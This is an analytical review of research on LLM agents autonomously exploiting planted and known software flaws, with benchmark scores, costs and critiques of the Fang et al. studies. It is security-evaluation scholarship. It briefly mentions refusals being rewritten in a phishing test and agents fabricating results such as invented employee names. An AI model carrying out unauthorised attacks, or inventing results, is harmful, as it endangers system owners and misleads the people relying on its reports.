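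Human help also made a large difference in some categories and very little in others, which a single average conceals. GPT-4 on its own solved none of the four code-breaking challenges in forty attempts, while one student team solved three of them with ChatGPT. In the miscellaneous category, GPT-4 alone succeeded in 40 per cent of its attempts, although only one of the eight teams had solved any of those challenges.

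Shao and colleagues conclude that human feedback can significantly reduce failures, and their breakdown of GPT-4's failed automated attempts makes this plausible. Of those attempts, 37 per cent ended without a solution, 29 per cent with a wrong flag, and 25 per cent with mistakes in using the command line. A knowledgeable person could have corrected many of the command-line mistakes immediately and prompted the model to continue when it stopped, but the study doesn't measure how often this would have led to the correct flag.

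In the automated runs, GPT-4 scored enough points that it would have placed 135th among the 1,176 human teams in the original qualifying round, ahead of about 88 per cent of them. The rank makes this result look more impressive than it was. The median team scored 225 points, less than half the mean of 587, so many teams had solved only a few easy challenges. GPT-3.5 reached the middle of the ranking with six solutions.

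A later experiment comes closer to isolating what a person contributes by typing the commands. Henke (2025), in *AutoPentest*, built an automated agent on GPT-4o, a 2024 successor to GPT-4, and compared it with manual use of the same model through ChatGPT. On the same three Hack The Box machines, both completed between 15 and 25 per cent of the subtasks, with the agent slightly ahead. The agent's runs cost $96.20 in total, against $20 for a month's ChatGPT subscription. Three machines are too few for firm conclusions, but the result fits the earlier studies. Relaying commands takes up a person's time without adding much to the model's ability, although a person can add much more by telling the model where to look.

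### Subtasks that score and subtasks that guide

Because complete break-ins were rare, researchers began to give credit for partial progress. Deng and colleagues did this with their 182 subtasks, which they used only for scoring, so the subtasks gave the model no help. GPT-4 took over neither of the two hard machines, but it completed 10 of the 34 subtasks on them.

People can also guide an agent by dividing a task into subtasks. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) did this for forty tasks from professional capture-the-flag competitions, because many of the full tasks were beyond the agents of the time. In its runs without this guidance, the best agents solved only tasks that human teams had finished within 11 minutes. These agents used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, OpenAI's o1-preview and Claude 3 Opus.

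An agent that is given the steps has an easier job. If it is asked first which file contains the flaw and then what password the file reveals, it knows that the flaw is in a file and that it should look for a password. People have done part of the planning, which is where the early agents were weak. Guided tests can measure whether a model has the individual skills, but testing whether it can combine them requires an unguided run.

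These are all historical results. Shapira, a security researcher who plays in capture-the-flag competitions himself, wrote in August 2026 that AI agents were solving challenges in live events and competing with human teams. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026) treats this as a problem of fair play. Its case studies cover websites, compiled programs and cryptography, a category in which GPT-4 had failed all forty attempts. Test designers have moved towards more lifelike challenges. Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues introduced one such test, DeepRed, in 2026 because they thought agents' abilities in realistic settings were poorly understood.

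### What a planted flaw leaves untested

Higher scores don't remove the limits of the format, in which there is always a flaw to find. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark included no machines without flaws, so an agent that reported a vulnerability everywhere would not have been penalized. On real systems, much of the work is ruling out promising leads. The benchmark's two hard machines tested this a little, since such machines often run services that look vulnerable but aren't, and none of the chatbots completed either one.

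The flag also shows whether the attack has worked. Shao and colleagues' agent could submit a possible flag and learn at once whether it was correct, which it needed because it was often wrong. Outside a competition, the agent has to judge its own success. The agents that Kinniment and colleagues tested were bad at this and often made up results. One was supposed to find a company's new employees and invented their names and email addresses. A person would still have to check such an agent's work at the end of the run.

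Most challenges don't penalise noisy attacks either. In Deng and colleagues' study, brute-force password guessing was the chatbots' most frequent unnecessary step, with 235 instances across the three models. This wastes some time on a practice machine, but on a company's network a burst of failed logins can lock accounts or alert the people defending it.

Models may also have memorised solutions to old challenges, which circulate online and could be in their training data. Deng and colleagues chose machines released after 2021 and asked the models whether they recognised them, but a model's answer to that question is weak evidence. Happe, Kaplan and Cito avoided the problem more convincingly by building their own machines.

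Happe, Kaplan and Cito also defend this kind of test against Fang and colleagues, who ran the website experiment and had dismissed such challenges as "toy problems". They reply that professional penetration testers spend most of their time on known vulnerabilities and insecure settings, which the challenges imitate, and seldom search for unknown flaws. This is a good argument for taking the scores seriously as a measure of how well an agent can exploit common mistakes. It is less useful for judging how an agent would do on a system that may contain none of those mistakes.

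## The test of GPT-4 on fifteen websites

Fang and colleagues tested whether a language model could break into a flawed website without being told the flaw or helped along the way. GPT-4 succeeded at least once on eleven of the fifteen flaws. An unattended GPT-3.5 agent had already taken over a Linux machine in 2023. Adams quotes Daniel Kang, one of the researchers, as calling the GPT-4 result "the first of a kind", which is therefore true of websites at most.

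### The websites and the agent

The researchers built the websites themselves and ran them in a sandbox, a closed environment where the agent could not harm anyone else's system. Each site had a front end, a back end and a database, and Fang and colleagues called them real websites apart from the sandboxing. A few months later, the same group's *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (2024) described them as mock "capture-the-flag" style websites. That description seems more accurate, because each site contained a flaw that someone had put there to be found.

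Fang and colleagues rated four of the flaws easy, six medium and five hard. The easy ones were standard examples of web hacking. One of the hard ones required a database attack on a site that returned no error messages, so the agent had to work out the structure of the database with almost no feedback.

The agent used a program-controlled browser that gave it the text of each page but not its appearance. It could also use a command line and write and run short programs. According to Fang and colleagues, building an agent like this takes as few as 85 lines of code with standard tools.

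The researchers supplied six documents about hacking. One was general, two covered SQL injection, two covered cross-site scripting and one covered making a server open internal pages. They checked that none explained how to attack these particular sites. But by a rough count, nine of the fifteen flaws were of types covered by the five specialized documents.

The instructions encouraged the agent to be creative at the start, to continue with approaches that were working, and to abandon those that were not. The researchers had noticed agents failing to do these things in other runs.

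GPT-4 attempted the attacks without any persuasion, and OpenAI's service did not block them. In the 2023 phishing test, by contrast, the supervisors had to rewrite ten refusals.

Fang and colleagues tested ten models: GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and eight open models, which anyone can download. Each model had five attempts at every flaw, all under the ten-minute limit.

### Eleven of fifteen flaws, 32 of 75 runs

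The best-known result, a success rate of 73.3 per cent, is a "pass at 5" rate. Under this rule a flaw counts as exploited if at least one of five attempts works, and GPT-4 exploited 11 of the 15. If every attempt counts separately, it succeeded in 32 of 75, or 42.7 per cent. Fang and colleagues report both rates. Adding up their results for each flaw shows how much depended on difficulty:

| Difficulty | Flaws exploited at least once | Successful runs |
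|---|---|---|
| Easy | 4 of 4 | 17 of 20 (85%) |
| Medium | 5 of 6 | 13 of 30 (43%) |
| Hard | 2 of 5 | 2 of 25 (8%) |
| All | 11 of 15 (73.3%) | 32 of 75 (42.7%) |

Fang and colleagues use pass at 5 because an attacker needs to succeed only once. This is reasonable when attempts are cheap and nobody reacts to the failures, as in the sandbox.

An unreliable agent can still score well on this measure, though. If an agent succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in five is 1 − (1 − p)⁵. For an agent that succeeds one time in five, that is 67 per cent. On three of the eleven flaws it exploited, including both of the hard ones, GPT-4 succeeded only once in five attempts. If its true success rate on each of the three was one in five, it would probably miss at least one of them in a repeat of the test.

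GPT-4 might have been able to exploit some of the four flaws that it failed to exploit in all five attempts. An agent with a one-in-five chance of success per attempt fails five times in a row about a third of the time.

GPT-4 succeeded every time on the simplest SQL injection and on cross-site request forgery. Fang and colleagues suspect that both appeared often in its training text, because they are standard examples of web hacking. Other attacks took much longer. The average number of tool calls in a successful run ranged from 5 to 48, depending on the flaw. One database attack of medium difficulty took about 44, or 38 not counting detours.

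In one of the cases where GPT-4 succeeded only once, it had to start with the right kind of attack. If it started with another kind, it never tried the right one. The researchers suggest having GPT-4 work through a list of attacks, which might well help, but a person would then be doing some of the planning.

### GPT-3.5 and the open models

GPT-3.5 succeeded in 2 of 75 runs, both times against the same SQL injection flaw, and the open models never succeeded. Fang and colleagues call this a "scaling law". The term normally means a measured relationship between a model's size or training and its performance, and two models scoring above zero are too few to establish one.

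OpenChat 3.5 was the best of the open models and one of the smallest. It tried the right kind of attack in 19 of its 75 runs but never completed one, because it could not use what the website sent back. Many of the others, including a version of Llama 2 ten times OpenChat's size, failed because they used the tools incorrectly. So a score of zero could mean that a model knew little about hacking or that it couldn't operate a browser. The comparison was also uneven, because OpenAI's two models ran on a service that OpenAI had designed for them.

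Fang and colleagues expected open models to catch up with further tuning, and those models since have. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), an open model from Alibaba's Qwen family gained full control of a server through a planted web flaw in 64 per cent of the runs in which it did not refuse.

### What the documents and instructions contributed

To find out how much their own preparation mattered, Fang and colleagues tested GPT-4 without the documents, without the detailed instructions, and with neither. Removing both cut its pass-at-5 rate from 73.3 per cent (eleven flaws) to 13 per cent (two). Removing only the documents hurt performance more than removing only the detailed instructions. In both of those cases, GPT-4 exploited few of the medium flaws and none of the hard ones.

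Adams writes that the agent could hack into websites "without prompting", which is nearly the opposite of what this test found.

The loss of the two hard flaws is weaker evidence than it looks, because the full agent had succeeded in only two runs on them. An agent with a one-in-five chance of success per attempt would fail all ten attempts about 11 per cent of the time. But bad luck does not plausibly explain the overall fall from eleven flaws to two.

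This preparation appears to have taken people little work, but it had a very large effect on what the agent did by itself. The documents were public, and the instructions, as far as Fang and colleagues describe them, were general advice that would apply to almost any website.

Newer agents seem to need less of this help. *Baselines Before Architecture* (Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary, 2026) tested OpenAI's coding agent Codex on 104 web challenges published by XBOW. Running on GPT-5 with its ordinary instructions, Codex solved 70 challenges in each of two rounds. It solved 64 and 58 when given detailed advice on security testing, and 60 and 68 when given a different set of security instructions. Two rounds are too few to prove that the advice did harm, but the results show no sign of the large benefit GPT-4 got from it.

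People had still done plenty of preparation, since OpenAI's staff had written Codex's ordinary instructions and the program that connects the model to its tools. An attacker who uses such a product doesn't have to do that work.

### $9.81 against $80

Fang and colleagues estimated the cost from five runs of the full agent, which averaged $4.189 each in model fees. Dividing by the success rate gives $4.189 / 0.427 = $9.81. This is the expected cost of a successful hack, although the paper's introduction presents it as the cost of an attempt.

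The cost per success varies widely around the average. At the same price per run, it is about $5 for the easy flaws and about $52 for the hard ones. GPT-4 failed in all twenty runs on four of the flaws, so those have no cost per success.

To estimate the cost of a human analyst, the researchers carried out several of the attacks themselves and estimated that an analyst needs about 20 minutes to check a website for a vulnerability. They assumed five attempts at $50 an hour, which comes to $83, and rounded this to $80. Nobody timed an analyst or measured how often one succeeds, although Adams writes that the tests demonstrated that agents were quicker and cheaper than people. Most of the difference in cost comes from the assumption of five attempts. An analyst who succeeded at the first attempt would cost about $17, less than twice as much as the agent.

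The $9.81 estimate for the agent excludes the time people spent building the scaffold, collecting documents, choosing targets and checking results, and the $80 estimate for the analyst excludes everything an employer pays beyond the salary. A conventional scanner may be cheaper than either, but it isn't included in the comparison.

Fang and colleagues say that these are rough figures, intended to show that such attacks could be affordable. Later prices support this. Dhakal and colleagues paid $27.71 to run Codex with GPT-5 on a full round of 104 challenges, or about 40 cents for each one solved. However, their failed runs cost 51 cents on average, compared with 15 cents for successful ones. An attacker who sends an agent to websites that may have no flaw will spend most of the money on failures.

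### Fifty real websites

Fang and colleagues also tried the agent outside the sandbox. They left out static sites and those built from secured templates, and looked for older sites, which they thought were more likely to be unmaintained. This left about fifty. GPT-4 found a cross-site scripting flaw on one of them.

The site recorded no personal information, so the researchers concluded that the flaw caused no concrete harm. They looked for the owner's contact details, couldn't find any, and chose not to name the site. But at the end of the paper they call their results "the first examples of concrete harm from frontier models". None of their reported results fits that description, because all the other successes were against their own test sites.

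GPT-4's rate of one in fifty can't be compared directly with its 11 in 15 in the sandbox, because every sandbox site had a flaw and nobody knows how many of the fifty did. GPT-4 may have found the only vulnerable site or missed many others. Running a scanner on the same sites, or having a person test them, would have given some idea of how many were vulnerable. If each site took one run at the average price, the search cost about $210 and turned up one flaw of little obvious use to an attacker.

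People did more here than in the sandbox, because they had to find promising targets first. They have said little about how they did this. *Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security* (Happe and Cito, 2025), a review of 19 papers on AI hacking, describes the sites as hand-curated and "of undefined provenance". Fang and colleagues do not mention asking the owners for permission. They say they used sandboxed sites to avoid disrupting real systems or breaking the law, but they do not explain how the test on live sites fits with that.

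### The missing scanner

On 19 February 2024, less than two weeks after the paper appeared, the security researcher Chris Rohlf (2024) went through it passage by passage in *No, LLM Agents Cannot Autonomously "Hack" Websites*. His most important objection is that conventional tools can already do much of what GPT-4 did. He names sqlmap, a tool for SQL injection, and Burp, a toolkit for testing websites, both of which can find and exploit the same kinds of flaw by trying many inputs. Sqlmap has long been able to carry out even the blind database attack.

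He is right that Fang and colleagues made no such comparison. Happe and Cito list no baseline for the website study, whether human testers, other AI agents or conventional tools.

Rohlf's comparison of the number of steps is less convincing. He presumes that each tool call is one request to the website, and on that basis he finds GPT-4's numbers similar to what he would expect from ordinary tools, or perhaps a little lower. But GPT-4 could write and run programs, and a single call that runs a program can send many requests.

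The group's next paper, in April 2024, did include two conventional tools, ZAP and Metasploit, and both scored zero, as The Stack reported. That test used publicly known flaws in real software, so it doesn't show how a scanner would have done on the fifteen websites.

A score of zero may also be due more to the set-up than to the tool. Happe and Cito point out that ZAP's basic automatic scan stops after one minute by default, which is too short to cover a site properly, and that its results depend heavily on the plugins and rules in use.

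The choice of tool matters too. *An Evaluation of the Semantic Understanding Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2026) compared four language models with three conventional tools at detecting attacks, which is a different task from hacking a site. The language models detected 95 to 98 per cent of the attacks, generally with many false alarms. Burp detected 104 of the 117 attacks and raised no false alarms on 75 harmless cases, and only one language model beat it by a statistically significant margin. ZAP detected 90 attacks but raised an alarm on 56 of the harmless cases. The third tool, sqlmap, specialises in SQL injection and detected only about 15 per cent of the attacks, so using it as the baseline would make the language models look far ahead.

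An attacker can also combine an AI agent with conventional hacking tools. In *CVE-Bench* (2025), Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, including Fang and Kang, gave their agents sqlmap.

### Withheld websites and instructions

Rohlf also complains that outsiders could not inspect the websites, the instructions or the documents. Fang and colleagues had already argued that security researchers commonly describe a method without releasing the code or detailed steps, and that the risks of releasing them here outweighed the benefits. They offered details to other researchers on request and told OpenAI about their findings before publishing.

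This is a decent argument for withholding the instructions and the list of documents, which had turned a weak agent into a fairly capable one, but a poor argument for withholding the websites. The attacks were old, as Rohlf notes, and a practice site with a planted flaw endangers nobody. If Fang and colleagues had published only the sites, anyone could have settled Rohlf's main objection by running a scanner on them.

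Happe and colleagues, who built the twelve Linux machines, classify the website study as not reproducible and say that its limited disclosure prevents comparison with earlier work. They published their own agent's code, test machines and logs, which shows that this kind of research could be done openly.

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment, but later researchers have run similar tests more openly. Dhakal and colleagues released their instructions, settings and a table of results for every attempt. Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs*, used 30 of the same 104 XBOW challenges and released their agents and records of the runs. Both studies confirm that an unattended agent can exploit planted web flaws, but they cannot confirm GPT-4's particular scores because they used newer models and different websites.

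### Could GPT-4 see the server's code?

Fang and colleagues write that during one database attack, GPT-4 read "the source code" and learned from it how the site used a visitor's input. Rohlf took this to mean that the agent could see the program on the server. An outside attacker usually can't see the parts of that program that a business wrote itself.

GPT-4 is supposed to have learned how the server builds its database queries. The page source that every browser receives doesn't normally reveal this, so ordinary access to the page probably doesn't explain it. Fang and colleagues don't say how GPT-4 learned it. The site may have displayed some of its own code, as some training sites do, or the agent may have had access to the code in another way.

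If GPT-4 could read the server's code on all fifteen sites, the test was much easier than attacking a stranger's website. Fang and colleagues say the agent had little or no feedback during the blind database attack, which is one reason to doubt that it could read the code on every site. Rohlf's suspicion is reasonable for the one example, but there isn't enough evidence to extend it to the rest.

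### Low success rates and later models

Rohlf considers GPT-4's success rates low for a model that probably cost tens of millions of dollars to train. But OpenAI paid for the training, and an attacker pays only about four dollars a run. It would make more sense to compare the rates with what an attacker could achieve in other ways for the same money, such as with a scanner, but the test did not include one.

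He also finds it strange to include password guessing, because it needs no intelligence if the attacker has a good list of names and passwords. This is true, but leaving it out would barely change GPT-4's success rate, which would be 40 per cent (28 of 70 runs).

The low scores did not last. The later tests used different targets, so the table is no exact measure of progress, but it also shows how much repeated attempts flatter a score:

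| Test | Model | Successful runs | Targets solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | GPT-4 | 32 of 75 (43%) | 11 of 15 (73%), in five attempts |
| Bouchari and colleagues, simplest agent | GPT-5 | 45 of 90 (50%) | 19 of 30 (63%), in three attempts |
| Dhakal and colleagues, Codex | GPT-5 | 140 of 208 (67%) | 81 of 104 (78%), in two attempts |
| Dhakal and colleagues, Codex | GPT-5.5 | 192 of 208 (92%) | 99 of 104 (95%), in two attempts |

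With GPT-4, five attempts raised the score by 30 percentage points. With GPT-5.5, a second attempt added only three points, because there was little left to gain. An agent can also become more reliable without solving more challenges overall. When Bouchari and colleagues gave their GPT-5 agent a separate planner and a component that reviewed its actions, it still solved 19 challenges at least once, but the number it solved in all three attempts rose from 12 to 16.

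The choice of model also made a large difference in their test. The same simple agent solved only 9 of the 30 challenges with GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. Even the better agents kept failing on some kinds of flaw, including blind SQL injection and errors in a site's business rules.

Newer models may have had an advantage because XBOW's challenges are public and could have been in their training data. Dhakal and colleagues planted a new random flag for every run, but a model could still have learned how a challenge works. Even so, the number of challenges solved per round rose from 70 with GPT-5 to 96 with GPT-5.5, using the same agent and instructions, and better models are the more likely explanation for most of that rise.

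### Which kind of autonomy the test supports

Rohlf accepts that the system is "an autonomous AI agent", although his title denies that language-model agents can hack websites autonomously. He mainly disputes that it did anything new. His objections do not contradict the claim that the system ran unattended. Even if every site was easy and a scanner could have done the same, no person took part between the start and the end of a run. That alone was not new, since a scheduled scanner also runs unattended.

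The claim that GPT-4 adapted is more interesting, and the evidence for it is fairly good. GPT-4 gave up attacks that failed and used what it had learned from the site to build long ones. OpenChat often chose the right kind of attack but never finished one, which suggests that knowing the standard attacks was not enough and that an agent also had to respond to the website. Fang and colleagues published only a few examples rather than complete logs, so readers can't tell how often GPT-4 adapted. It also had human help, because its instructions encouraged it to change course after a failure.

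GPT-4 was not autonomous in the third sense, because people chose its target and aim. "Autonomously" is a fair description of how it carried out the attacks once they had given it a website, a goal and some advice.

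## Exploiting a described flaw and finding an unknown one

In the website test, GPT-4 had to find each flaw before it could exploit it. Two months later, members of the same group tested it on 15 known flaws in real software (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*). GPT-4 exploited 13 of them (87 per cent) at least once in five attempts when given their public descriptions, but only one (7 per cent) without the descriptions.

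### Fifteen known flaws in real software

Fourteen of the flaws came from CVE records and the fifteenth from an academic paper on database attacks. Most were in web applications. Others were in a Python package and in container software, which isolates programs on a server from one another. The researchers chose open-source products in which they could reproduce the flaw and installed them in a sandbox. Eight of the fifteen flaws had a high or critical severity rating.

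The agent resembled the one in the website test, but it could also search the web, which later became the main point of dispute.

GPT-4 succeeded in 40 per cent of its attempts. GPT-3.5 and eight open models never succeeded, even with the descriptions. The conventional tools ZAP and Metasploit also scored zero, but that score includes several flaws the researchers could not run them on, such as the one in the Python package.

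GPT-4 failed on two flaws, and neither failure shows much about its knowledge of hacking. One flaw was in a web application whose menus the agent could not operate. The other had a detailed description in Chinese, which the researchers think may have confused the agent because its instructions were in English.

Fang and colleagues conclude that finding a flaw is harder than exploiting it, but finding the flaw seems to have been only part of GPT-4's difficulty. Without the descriptions, GPT-4 identified the right flaw in five of the fifteen cases but exploited only one of the five. If the descriptions had helped only by identifying the flaw, GPT-4 should have exploited about four of those five without them.

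There are several possible reasons for this. The researchers suspect that the context window limited the agent, which took about as many actions without a description of the flaw (21 on average) as with one (24). An agent that spends most of its actions looking for a flaw has few left for exploiting it. "Identifying" a flaw may have meant only that GPT-4 named the right type. The description may also have helped by letting the agent look up how other people had exploited the flaw.

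### Training cutoffs and web search

A language model learns from text collected up to a certain date, its training cutoff. Fang and colleagues put GPT-4's cutoff at 6 November 2023. The records for eleven of the fifteen flaws date from January to March 2024, so GPT-4 could not have read them in training. It exploited all four older flaws and nine of the eleven newer ones, which memory alone can't explain.

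(OpenAI launched the Assistants API on the same 6 November, so the researchers may have mistaken a release date for a cutoff. This would not hurt their argument, because the eleven flaws would also postdate an earlier cutoff.)

But a cutoff limits only what the model remembers, and an agent with a search tool can read a page published yesterday. Rohlf (2024) made this objection on 21 April in *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*. He had found public exploits for eleven of the fifteen flaws, all linked from the flaws' entries in the US government's National Vulnerability Database. Most were a few lines long. He doesn't say whether these eleven flaws are the same eleven that postdate the cutoff, but the two groups must share at least seven.

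Rohlf concluded that GPT-4 was probably combining existing pieces of code. He saw no evidence of what Fang and colleagues had called an "emergent capability", one that GPT-4 has and weaker models lack.

His explanation is plausible, and the researchers published no logs that could rule it out. OpenAI had asked them not to release their instructions. But his explanation doesn't account for all the results. The nine other models ran in the same framework and achieved nothing, so having a search tool was not enough. GPT-4 itself failed in 60 per cent of its attempts, a high rate if it only had to copy a few lines. One successful attack took 100 actions, and the agent spent 70 of them finding its way around a WordPress site, which a published exploit wouldn't have made much shorter.

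An agent that looks up an exploit and uses it still runs unattended, so it is autonomous in that sense even if Rohlf's objection is right. But it deserves less credit for adapting, because whoever wrote the exploit had already worked out the hard part.

### Retrieval or invention

Rohlf also proposed a better test, in which GPT-4 gets the CVE description but no internet access. He tried this on one flaw, and GPT-4 failed because the description lacked a technical detail that the public exploits include. This is weak evidence because he tested only one flaw and doesn't mention giving the model tools. An agent with a command line might have found the missing detail by experimenting.

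A convincing version of the test would use flaws disclosed after the model's cutoff, block the internet, and give the agent nothing that contains a working exploit. Running the same agent again with web search would show how much retrieval adds. Nobody seems to have done this with GPT-4 and the original fifteen flaws.

In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) tested whether agents using newer models could build exploits for known flaws, also called N-days, from security patches. A patch shows which part of a program the developers changed, and so where the flaw was. It usually reveals more than a CVE description does, but it is not an exploit.

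The first test used 18 patches for the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript. The agents had no internet access. They received the code changes but not the original bug report, and the researchers had removed the test that Mozilla's developers wrote for each fix.

Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's most capable model at the time, first had to make the old version crash without crashing the corrected one. It managed this for 14 of the 18 patches and built working exploits for eight. The first exploit took just under an hour, and all eight took about 12 hours. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.8, built two.

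The researchers made these runs somewhat easier by splitting the job into two stages and starting the second from the fastest crash in the first, so no single run went all the way from patch to exploit. They also targeted the JavaScript engine by itself, while an attack on somebody's browser would normally need further steps.

The second test is the better answer to Rohlf. It used 21 patches for the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, all released after every model's training cutoff. Microsoft doesn't publish the source code, so the agents worked from the compiled programs and Microsoft's short public advisories, again without internet access. Mythos Preview caused a crash with 18 of the patched flaws, and with eight it went from an ordinary user's account to full control of the computer. The eight exploits cost $15,700 in model fees, or about $2,000 each, and no other model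 completed one.

Mythos Preview could not have remembered these exploits or looked them up, so a language model can invent a working exploit for a known flaw, at least when it has the patch. This doesn't show that GPT-4 did so in 2024, when it may well have relied mostly on retrieval.

The test also omits much of a real attack. Xiao and colleagues note that an attacker would still have to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection.

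Memorisation is still a problem for tests that use older flaws. OpenAI reports that its GPT-6 Astra model scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which uses known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome. The company worried that the answers might have been in the model's training data, so it built another test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. On flaws from June to August 2026, Astra scored 39.0 per cent, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, an article that collects OpenAI's figures. The older GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 78.5 to 11.5 per cent.

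Some of the drop may be because the newer flaws are harder or because the two tests count success differently. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, ExploitBench combines the results of five attempts and gives credit for partial progress. Partial credit can't account for Astra's perfect score, because a model gets 100 per cent only by exploiting every flaw completely. Still, a high score on old flaws is not a reliable measure of a model's inventiveness.

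Researchers can also reduce the role of memory by moving a known flaw into a program that never had it. ZeroDayBench does this with 22 critical flaws. The best of three models scored 56.0 per cent, according to Cyber LLM Benchmark Hub's *ZeroDayBench* (2026). The agents had to find and repair the flaws, so the score does not show whether they could exploit them.

### Teams of agents without a description

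When the single GPT-4 agent had no description of the flaw, it usually chose one type of attack and kept trying variations of it. In *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (June 2024), the same group tried to fix this by dividing the work among several agents. A planning agent explored the website and decided what to try and on which pages. A manager agent then called on six other agents. Four of them each handled one type of attack, one used the scanner ZAP, and one was a generalist. The manager could pass on what one agent had learned to the next.

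The test used fifteen flaws in web software, although the paper's lists contain only fourteen. All became public after the training cutoff of the GPT-4 version used. The researchers also checked that the agents did not search for the flaws online, so Rohlf's objection does not apply here.

The team of agents exploited 53 per cent of the fifteen flaws at least once in five attempts, and succeeded in a third of all attempts. Based on the researchers' ratios, a single agent exploited about three of the flaws without a description and about eleven with one. Dividing the work therefore made up for much, but not all, of the missing information. A later revision of the paper estimates the cost of an exploit at $24.40 using a success rate of only 18 per cent per attempt, so the original rate of one third may have been too high.

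ZAP and Metasploit again scored zero. This comparison is fairer than April's because every flaw was in a web application. But in the researchers' main example, the agents received a working login to the site's administration pages, which many attackers lack.

Four flaws appear in both studies, and one of them, in the ticket reservation system alf.io, shows how valuable a description can be. Exploiting this flaw takes little more than knowing one address. GPT-4 succeeded in April with the description, but the team in June had no description and never found the address, because no page of the site mentioned it.

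### What "zero-day" means in the June study

Every flaw in the June paper already had a public CVE record, although the title suggests that the agents discovered flaws nobody knew about. The researchers use "zero-day" loosely to mean a flaw unknown to the people running a system or, in the paper's abstract, unknown to the agent.

About two weeks after the paper appeared, the security writer Bruce Schneier wrote in *Using LLMs to Exploit Vulnerabilities* (2024), "The LLMs aren't finding new vulnerabilities". Some of his readers then debated the definition of a zero-day.

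Rediscovering a flaw is much the same task as discovering it for an agent that has never read the record. But the result is weaker evidence about unknown flaws. People had already found these flaws, so they were probably easier to find than the ones still undiscovered. The researchers also gave the team only targets already known to be vulnerable.

One run may have been an exception, because the agent exploited a cross-site scripting flaw other than the one in the CVE record. The researchers don't say whether anyone had already reported that flaw.

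Even a new flaw is usually an instance of a known type. The June paper distinguishes between a class of vulnerability, such as SQL injection, and a specific instance of it in one product. The specialist agents had documents about the classes and had to find the instances. Finding an instance takes some adaptation, but far less originality than inventing a new kind of attack.

### CVE-Bench

Zhu and colleagues built CVE-Bench to study the same question with more flaws. It contains 40 critical-severity flaws in web applications, all published between 1 May and 14 June 2024. Setting up each application and reproducing its exploit took the researchers 5 to 24 hours. The agent runs with or without the official description of the flaw. It succeeds if it achieves any of eight goals, such as stealing data from the database or logging in as an administrator, and a program checks the result.

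With GPT-4o and five attempts, the best agents exploited 13 per cent of the flaws without a description and 25 per cent with one. (The paper's introduction gives 13 per cent as the best result with a description, but the results and conclusion both give 25.) A description roughly doubled the best score, whereas in April 2024 it had multiplied GPT-4's score by thirteen. The team design that had reached 53 per cent in June 2024 scored at most 13 per cent without a description in this test. The model and the flaws were different, but the fall suggests that the earlier result depended a lot on which fifteen flaws the researchers chose.

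The scoring also makes the comparison less clear, because an agent can reach a goal through a flaw other than the intended one. In one case, the general-purpose agent AutoGPT received a description of a flaw in a payroll program but got in through an easier flaw in the login form. AutoGPT scored higher without descriptions than with them, because without one it could use whichever flaw was easiest. Any way in would serve an attacker, but CVE-Bench therefore measures whether an agent can break in, not whether it can find a particular flaw.

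Of the team's successes without a description of the flaw, 68 per cent involved getting into the database. Zhu and colleagues credit these to sqlmap, a conventional program, so the language model should not get all the credit for finding those flaws.

*CyberEvolver* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested four models, all from Chinese developers, on a later version of CVE-Bench. It compared a simple agent with one that revises its own scaffold after failed attempts, and allowed up to 16 attempts on each flaw. The simple agent exploited 15 to 20 per cent of the flaws without a description and 27.5 to 37.5 per cent with one. The self-revising agent exploited 25 to 37.5 per cent without a description and 32.5 to 45 per cent with one. When it used Qwen3, the self-revising agent did equally well in both settings.

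The table shows the best results for each kind of agent. The numbers of flaws and attempts differ, so comparing the two columns is more useful than comparing the rows.

| Test | Agent | With a description | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues, April 2024 | GPT-4, single agent | 87% | 7% |
| Same group, June 2024 | GPT-4, single agent | About 73% | About 20% |
| Same group, June 2024 | GPT-4, team | Not tested | 53% |
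| Zhu and colleagues, 2025 | GPT-4o, best of three agents | 25% | 13% |
| Fan and colleagues, 2026 | Kimi K2.5, simple agent | 37.5% | 20% |
| Fan and colleagues, 2026 | Kimi K2.5, self-revising agent | 45% | 37.5% |

A description still helps in most cases, but an agent that can learn from its failures needs it less. Stronger models than these four were available, so these scores are not an upper limit for 2026.

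OpenAI now runs CVE-Bench only without descriptions of the flaws. For GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, it also withheld the applications' source code, and it ran only 34 of the 40 tasks because of technical problems. In the GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI says its security experts consider the flaws "relatively straightforward". The GPT-5.6 models did slightly better than earlier generations. OpenAI now routinely tests whether its models can find flaws without human help, which was an open research problem in April 2024.

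BountyBench tests the same question in finer detail. According to Menders, it uses 25 real systems and 40 flaws for which companies had paid rewards of between $10 and $30,485. The agent receives information in steps, from nothing about the flaw to a specification of exactly what to exploit. This is a better design than giving either a full description or none, because it can show which piece of information makes the difference.

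### Flaws that nobody had reported

Schneier's remark about new vulnerabilities was correct in 2024 but is now out of date. The security company Irregular tests whether agents can find and exploit unreported flaws in current commercial software and hardware. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 19 of the 197 challenges. One of the flaws let people with read-only access to a widely used database change and delete its contents.

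Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra then found and exploited several unknown flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed, including some in widely used software and mobile devices. In OpenAI's test with the 20 recent flaws, Astra's task was to exploit flaws that were already public, but it also found two unknown ones in V8 and used them in an exploit.

In other cases, people may have done more of the work. OpenAI's researchers used a security version of the model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, to find two more V8 flaws, which Google has since fixed. Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026) doesn't make clear how the researchers and the model divided the search.

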